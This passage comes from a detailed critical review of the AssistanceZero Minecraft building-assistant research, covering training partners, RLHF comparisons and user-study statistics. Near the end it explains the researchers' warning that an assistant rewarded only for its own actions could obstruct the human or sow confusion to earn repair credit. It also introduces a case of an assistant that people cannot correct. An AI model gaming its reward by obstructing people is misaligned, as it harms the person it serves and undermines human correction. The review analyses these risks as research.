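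The small number of examples is a more serious limitation. Nine games contain at most 13,500 steps, while AssistanceZero practised for 8.2 million. The best settings also used the longest training time and the lowest learning rate tested, which suggests that a wider search might have found better ones. The SFT assistant imitated an expert who was a very good helper, so a perfect copy would have been very good too. The experiment therefore shows that nine games were not enough to learn this skill by imitation, but it doesn't show how well imitation would work with hundreds or thousands of expert games, which would be expensive to collect.

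### The missing comparison with RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they did not train an RLHF assistant. They give three reasons. First, RLHF normally treats the assistant as the only agent, whereas the building game has two. Second, RLHF annotators usually compare single responses, and single actions in the game are hard to judge. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is unclear whether moving left is more helpful than moving up. Third, they cite evidence that SFT alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

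The first two reasons apply to the most common form of RLHF, but other forms avoid both problems. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) compare whole conversations instead of single responses. They point out that a rater often needs to see how a conversation continues to tell whether the chatbot should have answered at once or asked for details. In a simulated lesson between a teacher and a student, their methods clearly outperformed versions that learned from judgements of single turns. In the building game, annotators could watch two stretches of play and choose the one in which the assistant was more helpful.

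Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind had already used RLHF in a three-dimensional world with two players in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their agent carries out a person's spoken or typed requests in a virtual playroom, such as putting one object next to another. Annotators watched recordings and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake, averaging 14 marks per five-minute episode. A reward model learned to predict these judgements, and its predictions then served as the reward for training the agent with reinforcement learning.

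The resulting agent succeeded in 89% of its interactions with people. This was 93% of the success rate of humans in the same role, and better than an agent trained by imitation alone. But the project needed 5.1 million marks, far more than a university group could easily collect. The person in the playroom also told the agent what to do, while the assistant in the building game has to work out the goal by watching.

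Cost is therefore a better reason for leaving out RLHF than the difficulty of judging actions. But in the building game, a program that knows the blueprint could cheaply replace annotators, because it can measure progress exactly. With such perfect feedback, RLHF would amount to reinforcement learning on the true reward, which is close to what Laidlaw and colleagues tried with PPO.

RLHF still differs from these PPO experiments in one important way, which is that it starts from an assistant that has already learned by imitation. The agent of Abramson and colleagues also started this way, and it kept training to imitate people while it learned from rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues describe no PPO assistant that started from the pretrained or SFT network. Starting there could prevent the failure they describe, because an assistant that already makes plausible placements would not learn so quickly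 that building is bad. Training such an assistant would have been the closest available test of RLHF, and it would have used only parts they had already built.

Their third reason, that SFT alone is often nearly as good, is weak in this game. It is based on language models, for which SFT works well. Here, the SFT assistant hardly helped at all, which left much room for later training to improve it.

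A study of chatbots shows that leaving out such a comparison can matter. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained some assistants in whole conversations with simulated users and another on single responses to real conversations, with language models as judges in both cases. On a benchmark of real user requests, the single-response assistant beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons. It also beat every assistant trained with a language model playing the user, and tied with one trained with a simulator that had been trained on real users' messages.

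The single-response method had an advantage on the benchmark, which tests only one reply to a fixed conversation. In simulated conversations, the assistant that had practised with the more realistic user did slightly better. All the assistants that practised with simulated users beat the starting model, so without the single-response assistant in the comparison, practice with any of those users would have looked like a clear improvement. Similarly, AssistanceZero's lead over SFT doesn't show how it would compare with a well-trained RLHF assistant.

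## The simulated human used in training

AssistanceZero learns how people behave only from the simulated human it practises with. The goal head learns what houses look like from the blueprints in the training set, but it needs the practice games to learn how to infer the blueprint from a human's actions.

The goal head therefore approximates the belief that would be correct for the simulated human, which can be wrong for a real person. As an invented example, suppose a location has a 30% chance of being stone in the blueprint, and the human then places stone there. If the simulated human does this 10% of the time when the blueprint shows stone and 0.01% of the time when it doesn't, the correct belief is 99.8%. If a real person places stone by mistake 1% of the time instead, the belief should rise only to 81%, so an assistant trained with the simulated human would be far too confident.

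The other heads have the same weakness because they learn from the same games. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so playing with real people does not correct these errors.

### Eight models and five people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, all of which are given the blueprint. Two were trained to build alone by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero, without data from human players. They represent the assumption that people act almost optimally. PPO's entropy bonus makes its model approximately Boltzmann-rational, a common description of human choice in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes still happen.

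Laidlaw and colleagues trained three models by behaviour cloning (BC) on recordings of five people in 18 games. Four of the five had played Minecraft before. In nine games, the person built alone and was told to be quick and efficient. In the other nine, the person had an experienced helper, and the two could communicate only through their actions. BC-alone learned from the solo games, BC-with-assistant from the games with a helper, and BC-combined from all 18. The SFT assistant also learned from the games with a helper.

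The last three models are versions of piKL, each of which adds search to one of the three BC models.

### Search with a human prior

piKL comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They wanted programs that play well but still choose moves a person might choose. Their search uses AlphaZero's selection rule, with one change to its ingredients: the prior P(a) comes from a network that imitates people.

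The constant c, the weight of the exploration bonus, decides how closely the search follows this prior. If c is very large, the bonus outweighs any difference in results, and the search reproduces the cloned policy. If c is close to zero, the search picks whatever earns the most reward. In between, it approximates the policy π that maximises

Σ Q(a) × π(a) − λ × KL(P ‖ π), summed over all a

where Q(a) is the value of an action and the weight λ grows with c. Suppose the cloned policy waits 80% of the time and places a correct block 20% of the time, and placing the block is worth 1 more than waiting. With λ at 10, the human places the block 22% of the time. With λ at 1 this rises to 45%, and with λ at 0.1 to 92%.

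In the building game, piKL has access to the blueprint, so its search can calculate the exact reward for each block. It has no value head, so it counts only the rewards reached within the search. Because search gives zero probability to every action it never tried, Laidlaw and colleagues instead use a formula for the policy that the search would reach after infinitely many simulations, which gives every possible action some probability.

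### Predicting people and keeping up with them

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well each model predicts real actions and how fast it builds. They measured prediction by cross entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's actual action, so lower is better. *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* explains that they trained the BC and piKL models on data from some of the five people and tested them on another, so a model could not score well by memorising one person's habits.

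| Human model | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with helper | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| BC-alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| BC-with-assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| BC-combined | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL-alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
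| piKL-with-assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL-combined | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

If the cross entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 1.89 means that BC-combined typically gave the person's action a probability of about 15%. The figure is 14% for piKL-combined, about 1 in 940 for AlphaZero and about 1 in 200,000 for PPO. PPO did worse than guessing at random among all 12,107 actions, which would score 9.4. This is possible because cross entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. People pause, take detours and change their minds, and a near-perfect builder gives such actions almost no probability.

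The BC models predict people's actions best but build much more slowly than people do. After ten minutes, BC-combined has finished 41% of the house, while people have finished 80%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, in which a small mistake leads to a half-built house unlike any in the recordings, so the model predicts less accurately and makes more mistakes.

With only 18 games to learn from, BC-combined also depends heavily on two measures against overfitting. Training randomly switches off parts of the network, a method called dropout, and randomly swaps block types in both the blueprint and the person's actions, so that the network learns to match the blueprint whatever the material. Without dropout, the cross entropy in solo games rises from 1.89 to 2.56. It rises to 2.41 without the swaps and to 2.13 without the model's memory. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest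 that memory lets one model represent people of different skill, since a player's earlier actions show how skilled they are.

piKL-combined comes much closer to human speed, at the price of slightly worse predictions. The constant c sets the balance:

| Version of piKL-combined | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with helper | Built after 5 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
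| c = 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 60% | 82% | 92% |
| c = 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| c = 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 36% | 65% | 88% |

Laidlaw and colleagues set the constant to 30 partly because that value matched people's building speed, so the match is not independent evidence that piKL behaves like a person. Using a single constant also gives the simulated human roughly one level of skill. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) instead varied the corresponding weight at random to imitate players of different skill, then trained a partner for them.

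In chess and Go, search had improved both playing strength and the prediction of human moves. Jacob and colleagues started from a network that predicted 53.2% of the moves of chess players rated around 1900. Adding a search of 50 simulations raised the accuracy to 54.3% with c at 2 but lowered it to 52.4% with c at 0.5. With some settings, the search beat the original network in more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves better.

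In the building game, search made predictions worse at all three settings, especially when the person had a helper. With c at 30, adding search to BC-combined raised the cross entropy by 0.09 for people alone and by 0.21 for people with a helper. The other two pairs of models show the same pattern. One likely reason is that piKL plans as though the other player does nothing, so it doesn't account for a person leaving a wall for the helper to finish.

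### Every assistant with every human

Prediction and speed matter only if they lead to a better assistant, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight models, in 100 games per pairing. The table gives the number of blocks that the simulated human placed or broke. The second and third columns are averages of their results for individual pairings.

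| Assistant's training partner | With the three BC humans | With the three piKL humans | Median over all eight humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 189 | 244 | 241 |
| PPO | 187 | 228 | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 183 | 214 | 212 |
| BC-alone | 166 | 207 | 204 |
| BC-with-assistant | 161 | 194 | 190 |
| BC-combined | 162 | 205 | 201 |
| piKL-alone | 173 | 185 | 181 |
| piKL-with-assistant | 159 | 180 | 176 |
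| piKL-combined | 162 | 182 | 182 |

The PPO and AlphaZero models made the worst training partners, and the piKL models made the best. The median share of the house that the pair completed varied only from 84% to 89%, compared with 87% for the humans alone.

The median favours piKL somewhat, because three of the eight test humans are piKL models. But the assistants trained with piKL-with-assistant and piKL-combined did as well with the BC humans as the assistants trained with BC humans, so training with a faster partner did not make them worse with a slow one. Suh and colleagues found a similar benefit for chatbots, where the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user also did best with simulated users that were not used in its training.

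The PPO human, by contrast, placed or broke more blocks with an assistant (between 401 and 537) than alone (389), even with the assistant that had trained with it. It finishes 96% of a house in five minutes, which gives an assistant little time to work out the goal, and it probably used the extra actions to repair the assistant's mistakes.

Human models that predicted actions better did not reliably produce better assistants. BC-combined had the lowest cross entropy, but the human still took a median of 201 actions with its assistant. piKL-with-assistant had one of the highest cross entropies among the six models based on recordings, and its assistant had the best median, 176. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, similarly concluded that a robot can infer a person's goal less accurately even when its human model predicts actions more accurately. In the building game,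 cross entropy counts every action equally, including whether a person steps left or up, which often reveals little about the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with piKL-combined for their remaining experiments, including the study with people. The three piKL assistants did about equally well, given the noise in 100 games, and piKL-combined predicted people best of the three. The cross-play test can't show which of the eight assistants would help real people most, because all the partners in it are programs.

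### A human who does not teach

Because piKL assumes that the other player does nothing, its search never favours an action for the information it would give the assistant. Suppose the human can either place the next block of a stone wall now, or walk for two steps and then place the first block of a wooden roof. With a discount factor of 0.95, the wall block is worth 1 and the roof block 0.90, so the search favours the wall. If the roof block would prompt the assistant to build the rest of the roof, placing it first could be much better for the pair.

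A human model that planned for the assistant's responses would have to change as the assistant learned, but an assistance POMDP requires a fixed human model. The planner that Malik and colleagues describe in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* can handle a human who plans this way, but only in small games.

Their cooking game shows how much teaching can be worth. A sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and a soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. A human who ignores the robot picks any useful ingredient at random, which means meat or bread for a sandwich and any of the three for soup. If both recipes were equally likely at first and she picks bread, the chance of soup is

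(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 40%

so the robot leans towards the sandwich. A human who wants soup will send this misleading signal two times out of three.

In the solution with a teaching human, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would be a waste if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich, because she would otherwise have made tomatoes. In simulations with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the pair with the teaching human always prepared the right dish, while the pair with a human who acted as if alone failed up to half the time.

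Malik and colleagues also paired robots with humans who behaved differently than the robots expected, in a game with four recipes. A robot that expected an error-free solitary human succeeded every time with an error-free teaching human, but only 70% of the time with the solitary human it expected. Another robot expected a solitary human who makes mistakes, which is closer to AssistanceZero's situation. It succeeded 75% of the time with the error-free teaching human and 67% of the time with an error-free solitary human. Teaching can therefore help a robot that doesn't expect it, so an assistant trained with piKL might also benefit if real people teach.

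There is some evidence that people try to teach an assistant their goal through their actions. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one designed for a person who teaches and the other for a person who acts as if alone. The first was clearly more successful only with five recipes, the largest number tested, but ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they behaved the same way with both robots, and one said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. However, the participants knew which robot was designed for teaching, most had a technical background, and each dish took only two turns. Building a house takes hundreds of actions, which makes it much harder to plan what to reveal.

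Training the assistant to expect a teacher would also be risky. Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game with a shared reward, a robot that wrongly expects teaching does no better than one that wrongly expects none, and it can do worse. The proof compares both with a robot that correctly expects no teaching. Having the human teach that robot can't lower the reward, because teaching is defined as acting at least as well for it. If the robot instead comes to expect teaching while the human still doesn't teach, the reward can't rise, because the robot already had the best response.

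Milli and Dragan then used recordings of 60 people moving through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Some of these people knew that a learner would study their moves. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching identified the safe tiles no more accurately than the robot that did not. Milli and Dragan attribute this to differences in how much people teach. Leaving teaching out of the search is therefore defensible, although *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a case in which a human cannot steer a robot that expects the human to act as if alone.

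piKL may also contain some teaching despite its search, because its prior comes from real people. In half the recordings behind piKL-combined, the person was building with a helper who could not see the blueprint and had every reason to make the goal clear. The recordings do suggest that people act a little differently with a helper: BC-with-assistant predicted them better than BC-alone did in those games, with cross entropies of 2.06 and 2.15. But the difference is small, and it could come from people avoiding the helper or watching it work.

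The search would preserve some kinds of any teaching in the prior better than others. If two correct blocks are equally close, both earn the same reward and the prior determines which comes first, so a habit of starting with the most informative block would remain. Waiting or walking out of the way to give a signal delays reward, so the search makes it rarer. The assistant can therefore learn to interpret the order in which people build, but it gets less practice with people who pause or take a detour to show what they want.

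## The study with human participants

Laidlaw and colleagues had 16 participants each build a house alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. On average, participants rated AssistanceZero well above the SFT assistant and below the human player. They placed and broke fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

### One house, built five times

Each participant got a different house, drawn at random from the test set. After answering questions about their age, gender and gaming experience, participants read a guide to the controls and built the house once alone for practice. They then built the same house four more times, once in each condition, and received a $20 gift card.

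Participants could display the whole transparent blueprint, only the blocks they could currently place, or no blueprint at all. The helpers could not see the blueprint, and Laidlaw and colleagues say that none of the helpers, including the human, had seen the houses before. The human helper presumably could not talk to participants, as in the games recorded for training, although the paper doesn't repeat this rule for the study.

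According to the paper's acknowledgements, the human helper was Micah Carroll, who was not an author but also does research on cooperation between people and AI. Laidlaw and colleagues do not say whether Carroll also played the helper in the nine games that the SFT assistant learned to imitate.

The researchers told participants nothing about the three helpers, including whether they differed, so the study was single-blind. Some participants may still have guessed from the way a helper played that it was a person. In a double-blind study, the people running the sessions also don't know which assistant a participant has. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a double-blind test of coding assistants with 18 people. The building study could have been double-blind for its two AI assistants, but not for the human helper.

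People build a house more efficiently once they have practised it, which gives later rounds an advantage. Laidlaw and colleagues balanced this with a Latin square, an arrangement in which each condition appears equally often in each position. They started from four random orders of the conditions and got 16 orders from them, one per participant, presumably by rotating each one. A random order and its rotations could look like this:

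| First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | SFT | AssistanceZero | Human helper |
| SFT | AssistanceZero | Human helper | Alone |
| AssistanceZero | Human helper | Alone | SFT |
| Human helper | Alone | SFT | AssistanceZero |

Each condition appears once in each position, so practice helps all four equally on average. But rotation does not balance which condition comes just before another. In this example, AssistanceZero directly follows the SFT assistant in three of the four orders, and participants may overrate a mediocre assistant if they have just used a useless one. Starting from four random orders should cancel out some of this effect, but probably not all.

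### How participants rated the helpers

After each round, participants answered survey questions on a five-point scale. They gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1 ± 0.4 for overall helpfulness, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the SFT assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human helper. The ± values are 90% confidence intervals.

AssistanceZero scored 1.4 points higher than the SFT assistant. Treating the ratings as independent gives a margin of about 0.5, so the lead is clear even with 16 people. The human helper scored 0.9 points higher than AssistanceZero, with a margin of about 0.6. This lead is probably real, but it could be as small as about 0.3 points or as large as about 1.5, slightly more than the 1.4 points measured between the two AI assistants. Every participant rated all three helpers, so Laidlaw and colleagues could have compared each person's ratings directly, which would probably have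 given narrower margins.

A figure caption in the paper says that participants rated AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert human helper, while the main text describes "a sizeable gap". The main text fits the ratings better, because AssistanceZero closes only about 60% of the gap between the SFT assistant and the human helper.

The margins also show that participants disagreed. With 16 people, a 90% margin of 0.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9, so some participants must have rated AssistanceZero 2 or lower and others 4 or higher. Experience with Minecraft might explain part of the disagreement, since the survey's categories ranged from none to more than 100 hours. Laidlaw and colleagues do not break down the ratings by experience, and the groups in each category would have been very small.

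Participants also answered questions about whether the assistant understood their intentions, predicted the house well and learned from its mistakes, whether they could predict what it would do, and whether they wanted it to be more or less active. Another question was whether they preferred building with the assistant to building alone. This may be the most useful question for judging the assistant's practical value, because a helpfulness rating of 3 doesn't show whether they did. The paper charts the average answers to all these questions but gives no figures for them in its text. It does say that participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections and found the SFT assistant no help at all.

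### How many actions the assistant saved

Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much work each helper saved by counting the blocks that a participant placed or broke to finish the house, and dividing this by the number the same participant needed alone. Someone who took 300 actions alone and 240 with a helper would have a reduction of 20%. This gives small and large houses equal weight, but all three results for a participant depend on a single solo round, and if that round went badly, every helper appears to save more work than it did.

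Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided t-test, p < 0.05). The size of the reduction appears only in a chart whose axis is marked from −40% to +20%.

A one-sided test can detect only a reduction. The result means a 90% confidence interval for the change would lie entirely below zero. A two-sided test, which also allows for an increase, would double the p-value, which might then be above the usual threshold of 0.05. An increase was plausible, since the simulated human trained with PPO had taken more actions with every assistant than alone.

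Statistical significance is also a poor measure of how large the saving was. If the change in actions had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across the 16 participants, an average reduction of either 11% or 35% would be enough to pass the test. Laidlaw and colleagues report this test only for AssistanceZero against building alone, and report no test of whether it saved more actions than the SFT assistant.

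The number of blocks a participant places and breaks leaves out walking, waiting and the attention needed to keep track of the assistant. An assistant could spare someone 50 of these actions and still slow them down if they kept stopping to check its work. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report how long participants took in each condition, although they had measured how fast people build alone for their comparison of human models.

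Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did measure speed in *MindZero*. They trained a language model to infer a person's goal from their actions, and judged the resulting assistant by how much faster the human finished a simulated block-moving task. They also report that it gave people effective help in real time. But their assistant works differently and has different tasks, so its success does not replicate the building study.

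### Limits of the design

Participants had already built their house once before the first test round, and four times before the last. They probably made fewer mistakes than a first-time builder, and they knew what came next without studying the blueprint. Their actions could therefore be easier for an assistant to interpret, but a good assistant would also have fewer mistakes to prevent. It is hard to say whether AssistanceZero would do better or worse with someone new to the house.

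Participants also played only one round with each helper. A person who played with AssistanceZero for several hours might learn to start a wall and leave the rest to it, or which of its behaviors to watch for. The study therefore measures how well the assistant works with first-time users, and the benefit could grow with practice.

The blueprint fixed every block of the house in advance, but people who design their own houses often change their minds. If a player builds half a wall in stone and then decides on wood, the stone blocks are evidence for a goal the player has abandoned. Neither the study nor the simulations tested goals that change during building.

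The only human helper in the study was a skilled player who had the chance to improve over 16 sessions. An average Minecraft player might have received a lower rating, so the results do not show how AssistanceZero compares with human helpers in general.

The study also left out several assistants that could have helped explain the result. It had no PPO assistant, which is understandable given PPO's poor results in simulation. It also didn't test AssistanceZero's policy without search, a comparison that could have shown whether search helps more with people than with the simulated human. Because the study tested only the assistant trained with piKL-combined, it can't show whether the piKL models were better than the behaviour-cloned ones as training partners for an assistant that would work with people.

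Adding conditions would have made the sessions longer. People building alone had finished 95% of a house after 20 minutes, so five rounds could already take well over an hour. Testing fewer conditions per person, with more participants, would have avoided the longer sessions.

Laidlaw and colleagues published full videos of two participants, numbered 25 and 31. The numbering must therefore include people outside the 16, perhaps from pilot sessions or from the recordings used for training. The paper doesn't explain the numbering or mention excluding anyone.

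### Agreement with the simulations

The people and the simulated human ranked the two AI assistants in the same order:

| Helper | Helpfulness rated by people | Change in the simulated human's actions | Goal built by the assistant in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 ± 0.3 | −2% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 | −27% | 26.0% |
| Human helper | 4.0 ± 0.5 | Not tested | Not tested |

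This agreement matters because AssistanceZero, unlike the SFT assistant, had trained with the simulated human used in the test. Neither assistant had trained with the participants, so AssistanceZero's advantage can't come only from having learned how that simulated human behaves.

The human study and the simulations both show that AssistanceZero reduces the number of actions, but the paper's text gives the size of the reduction only for the simulated human. The counts also measure slightly different things, because participants finished the house in every condition while the simulated human often ran out of time. Some of the assistant's work in simulation therefore went into completing more of the house instead of saving actions.

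The simulations can't confirm the gap of 0.9 points because no human helper played with the simulated human. They do suggest that a better helper could have contributed more. AssistanceZero built 26.0% of the house, a little over a quarter of the 92.6% that the pair completed. A partner who understood the house as well as the builder could have done about half of that work.

### Has anyone repeated the study?

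As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the human study or any other measurement of how much the released assistant helps people. The evidence that AssistanceZero helps people therefore comes from its developers' own study of 16 participants.

The code and trained models are public, and PyPI (2025), an online index of Python packages, lists an October 2025 release of the code. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presents a Minecraft assistant based on the AssistanceZero setup but reports no measurements of its helpfulness.

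A replication would not require training a new assistant, and the original study's gift cards cost only $320 in total. Even without the human helper, a larger study could test the most important result, that people need fewer actions and less time with AssistanceZero than alone.

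## Waiting for the human and correcting mistakes

Laidlaw and colleagues published three short clips that show how AssistanceZero behaves during a game. Ratings and action counts measure only how much it helped.

In the foundation clip, the human digs the outline of a foundation while the assistant watches. The assistant then starts breaking the blocks inside the outline, and the two finish the hole together. In the roof clip, the human begins a roof and the assistant finishes it, which leaves the human free to work on another part of the house. In the wall clip, the assistant has mistakenly built the stone walls one block too high. The human breaks one block of the extra row, and the assistant helps remove the rest.

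Laidlaw and colleagues report that participants were impressed when the assistant broke several wrong blocks after a participant had broken one or two. The researchers don't report how many of the 16 participants commented on this.

Laidlaw and colleagues selected the clips and do not report how often the assistant behaves this way. A useful count would include both how often the assistant removes other wrong blocks after a person breaks one and how often it removes blocks that should have stayed. The full recordings of two participants are less selective, but two people are too few to estimate either rate.

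### How one action changes many predictions

Laidlaw and colleagues call these behaviours "emergent" because nobody programmed them separately. They follow from the expected rewards that the search calculates from the goal head's predictions. If a block belongs at a location with probability p, the expected reward is 2p − 1 for placing it and 1 − 2p for breaking it. Both values change sign when p crosses one half, and a single human action can make this happen at many locations.

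Suppose the assistant initially gives each block of ground an 80% chance of belonging where it is. Breaking one then has an expected reward of −0.6. Once the human has dug an outline around 20 blocks, the chance for each of those blocks might fall to 10%. Breaking any of them would then have an expected reward of +0.8, so the assistant could usefully work on all 20.

The wall clip needs a little more inference, because a person might break a block for several reasons. In this invented example, the human breaks a given block at a given moment with probability 0.1% if it belongs there and 5% if it doesn't:

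| Explanation | Belief before | Chance that the human breaks the block | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall has the right height | 70% | 0.1% | 4% |
| The whole top row is too high | 25% | 5% | 80% |
| Only this block is wrong | 5% | 5% | 16% |

Before the human breaks a block, the other blocks in the row each have a 75% chance of belonging there, so building them was reasonable. Afterwards the chance drops to about 20%, and breaking each one has an expected reward of about 0.6. If the human also breaks the next block, the assistant's belief that the whole row is too high rises above 99%. An assistant that is less sure after the first break may need to see the second before it breaks the rest, which would fit the participants' remark about "one or two".

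The network has to learn the pattern from practice games instead of carrying out this calculation. The assistant learns from a correction only within the current game, because the correction changes the network's memory of that game but not its weights. It can therefore make the same mistake in the next house.

Laidlaw and colleagues also describe the assistant as "understanding pragmatic communication", which usually means working out what someone intends to convey. The assistant's behavior in the clips doesn't require that ability. A person digging a foundation alone might well start with the outline, so the outline is evidence about the house whether or not the person means it as a signal. The assistant also had little practice with deliberate signals, because piKL's search plans as though the human were building alone.

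### Acting now or waiting

The reward gives the assistant little reason to defer to the human, though waiting can look like deference. An invented case with a single empty location shows this. The blueprint has stone there with probability q and air otherwise. The human is working elsewhere, and their next action will change the assistant's belief from q to r. The assistant can place stone now or wait one turn, and it can remove a wrong block on the next turn.

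If it places stone now, it expects 2q − 1 immediately, and it will break the block next turn if r has fallen below one half:

place now = (2q − 1) + γ × E[max(0, 1 − 2r)]

If it waits, it will place the block next turn if r is above one half:

wait = γ × E[max(0, 2r − 1)]

If the belief is correct, the average of r is q. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore leaves

place now − wait = (2q − 1) + γ × (1 − 2q) = (1 − γ)(2q − 1)

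This is positive whenever q is above one half, and r has dropped out of the result. With q at 0.6 and the discount factor γ at 0.95, the two options compare as follows:

| What the human's next action reveals | Place now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (r stays at 0.6) | 0.200 | 0.190 |
| A strong hint (r becomes 0.9 or 0.1) | 0.485 | 0.475 |
| The answer (r becomes 1 or 0) | 0.580 | 0.570 |

Better information adds the same value to placing the block now as to waiting, because the assistant can use it to remove a block it has already placed or to place one after waiting. The advantage of acting is therefore always 0.01, even if more turns follow.

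In this case, the assistant should act as soon as it is more likely to be right than wrong, no matter how much it is about to learn. This is a low threshold for interfering with someone's house. It is low because the assistant can recover almost all the reward it loses by making a mistake. Placing a wrong block reduces the reward by 1, and removing it adds 1 back, slightly discounted.

The result barely changes if the human repairs the location instead. Suppose the human goes there next turn and places the stone if it is missing or breaks it if it is wrong. The shared reward also counts the human's repair as +1, so the values are again 0.58 for placing the block and 0.57 for waiting. The human has to make a repair 40% of the time if the assistant places the block and 60% of the time if it waits, so placing it also saves the human work on average. A person might find it more annoying to remove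 a wrong block than to place a missing one, but the reward doesn't account for that.

In a real game, the assistant also has only one action per step, so it should usually place the blocks it is surest of before doubtful ones. By this reasoning, an assistant that stands and watches has probably found no change within reach that is more likely right than wrong. That is enough to explain why it waits at the start of the foundation clip, when most of the ground still looks as if it should stay.

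### When mistakes are harder to undo

Waiting becomes much more attractive if the assistant can't take the block back. In the example with the strong hint, placing stone would then be worth only the immediate 0.2, compared with 0.475 for waiting. The table shows how certain the assistant should be before it acts, if the next human action will move its belief to 0.9 or 0.1:

| When the assistant can remove a wrong block | Chance of stone needed to act now |
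|---|---|
| Next turn | 50% |
| Two turns after placing it | 63% |
| Five turns after | 76% |
| Ten turns after | 81% |
| Never | 86% |

If the human's next action were certain to reveal the answer and mistakes were permanent, the assistant should wait a turn unless it was already 95% sure. These figures assume that a wrong block loses no more reward than a correct one gains. If a permanent mistake lost ten times as much as a correct block gained, the assistant would need odds of more than ten to one of being right, even if it expected to learn nothing by waiting.

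The block-moving task that Zhang and colleagues use lies between these extremes. The human wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours, and the helper has to work out which two. Zhang and colleagues point out that a helper that decides late has little time left to help, while one that sets off too early towards the wrong goal can incur a large penalty when it changes its mind. The helper can undo its mistakes, but carrying the wrong block across the grid wastes many steps. An assistant trained in the building game gets little practice with this kind of caution, because it can usually break a wrong block in one step.

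### Acting in order to learn

An assistant could also act to get information, which researchers call active learning. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites an experiment by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to seek information and answer questions.

The assistant in the building game cannot ask a question, but it could place a block and see whether the human breaks it. Suppose there is a 45% chance that a row of 12 blocks belongs in the house, and otherwise none of the 12 do. The first block has an expected reward of −0.1, so an assistant that considered only the immediate reward would not place it. But if the human reliably breaks a wrong block on the next turn, the assistant can learn from one placement whether all 12 belong. If they do, it can place the other 11 for a discounted reward of about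 8.2. The test is clearly worthwhile if the human's other actions would reveal nothing about the row.

A test placement and an ordinary mistake can look identical to a viewer. The wall clip is more likely to show a mistake, because the assistant built the walls a full row too high when one block would have been enough for a test. All three clips show the assistant responding to information that the human provides, and none clearly shows it seeking information. To find out whether it does, someone could compare its placements when the human is close enough to respond with its placements in similar situations when the human is far away.

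### Rewarding only the assistant's own actions

The shared reward gives the assistant no reason to compete with the human for work. But some of the PPO assistants were trained only on the reward from their own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to prevent the human from acting so that it can take those actions itself.

Suppose the human is about to place a correct block. The assistant could get in the way, for example by standing where the human needs to go, and place the block itself one step later. This lowers the shared reward from 1 to 0.95, but if only the assistant's actions count, it raises the assistant's reward from 0 to 0.95.

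Human mistakes create a similar problem. When the human places a wrong block and the assistant removes it a step later, the shared reward is −1 + 0.95, or −0.05. The assistant's own reward is +0.95, because it gets credit for the repair but no penalty for the mistake. The assistant could therefore earn more reward by making the human's work more confusing.

Laidlaw and colleagues do not report that any assistant learned to obstruct the human. The best PPO assistant was trained this way, and the simulated human completed slightly more of the house with it than alone, so it can't have obstructed the human much. But that assistant built very little, and a more capable one would have more opportunity to learn that obstruction increases its reward. The warning does not apply to AssistanceZero, which trained on the shared reward.

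### A helper that the human cannot steer

Sharing the human's reward is still not enough to guarantee that a person can steer the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton University, gives an example in which a robot wants the same outcome as the human, reasons correctly from its assumptions, and builds the wrong thing whatever the human does. (A corrigible system is one that people can correct.)

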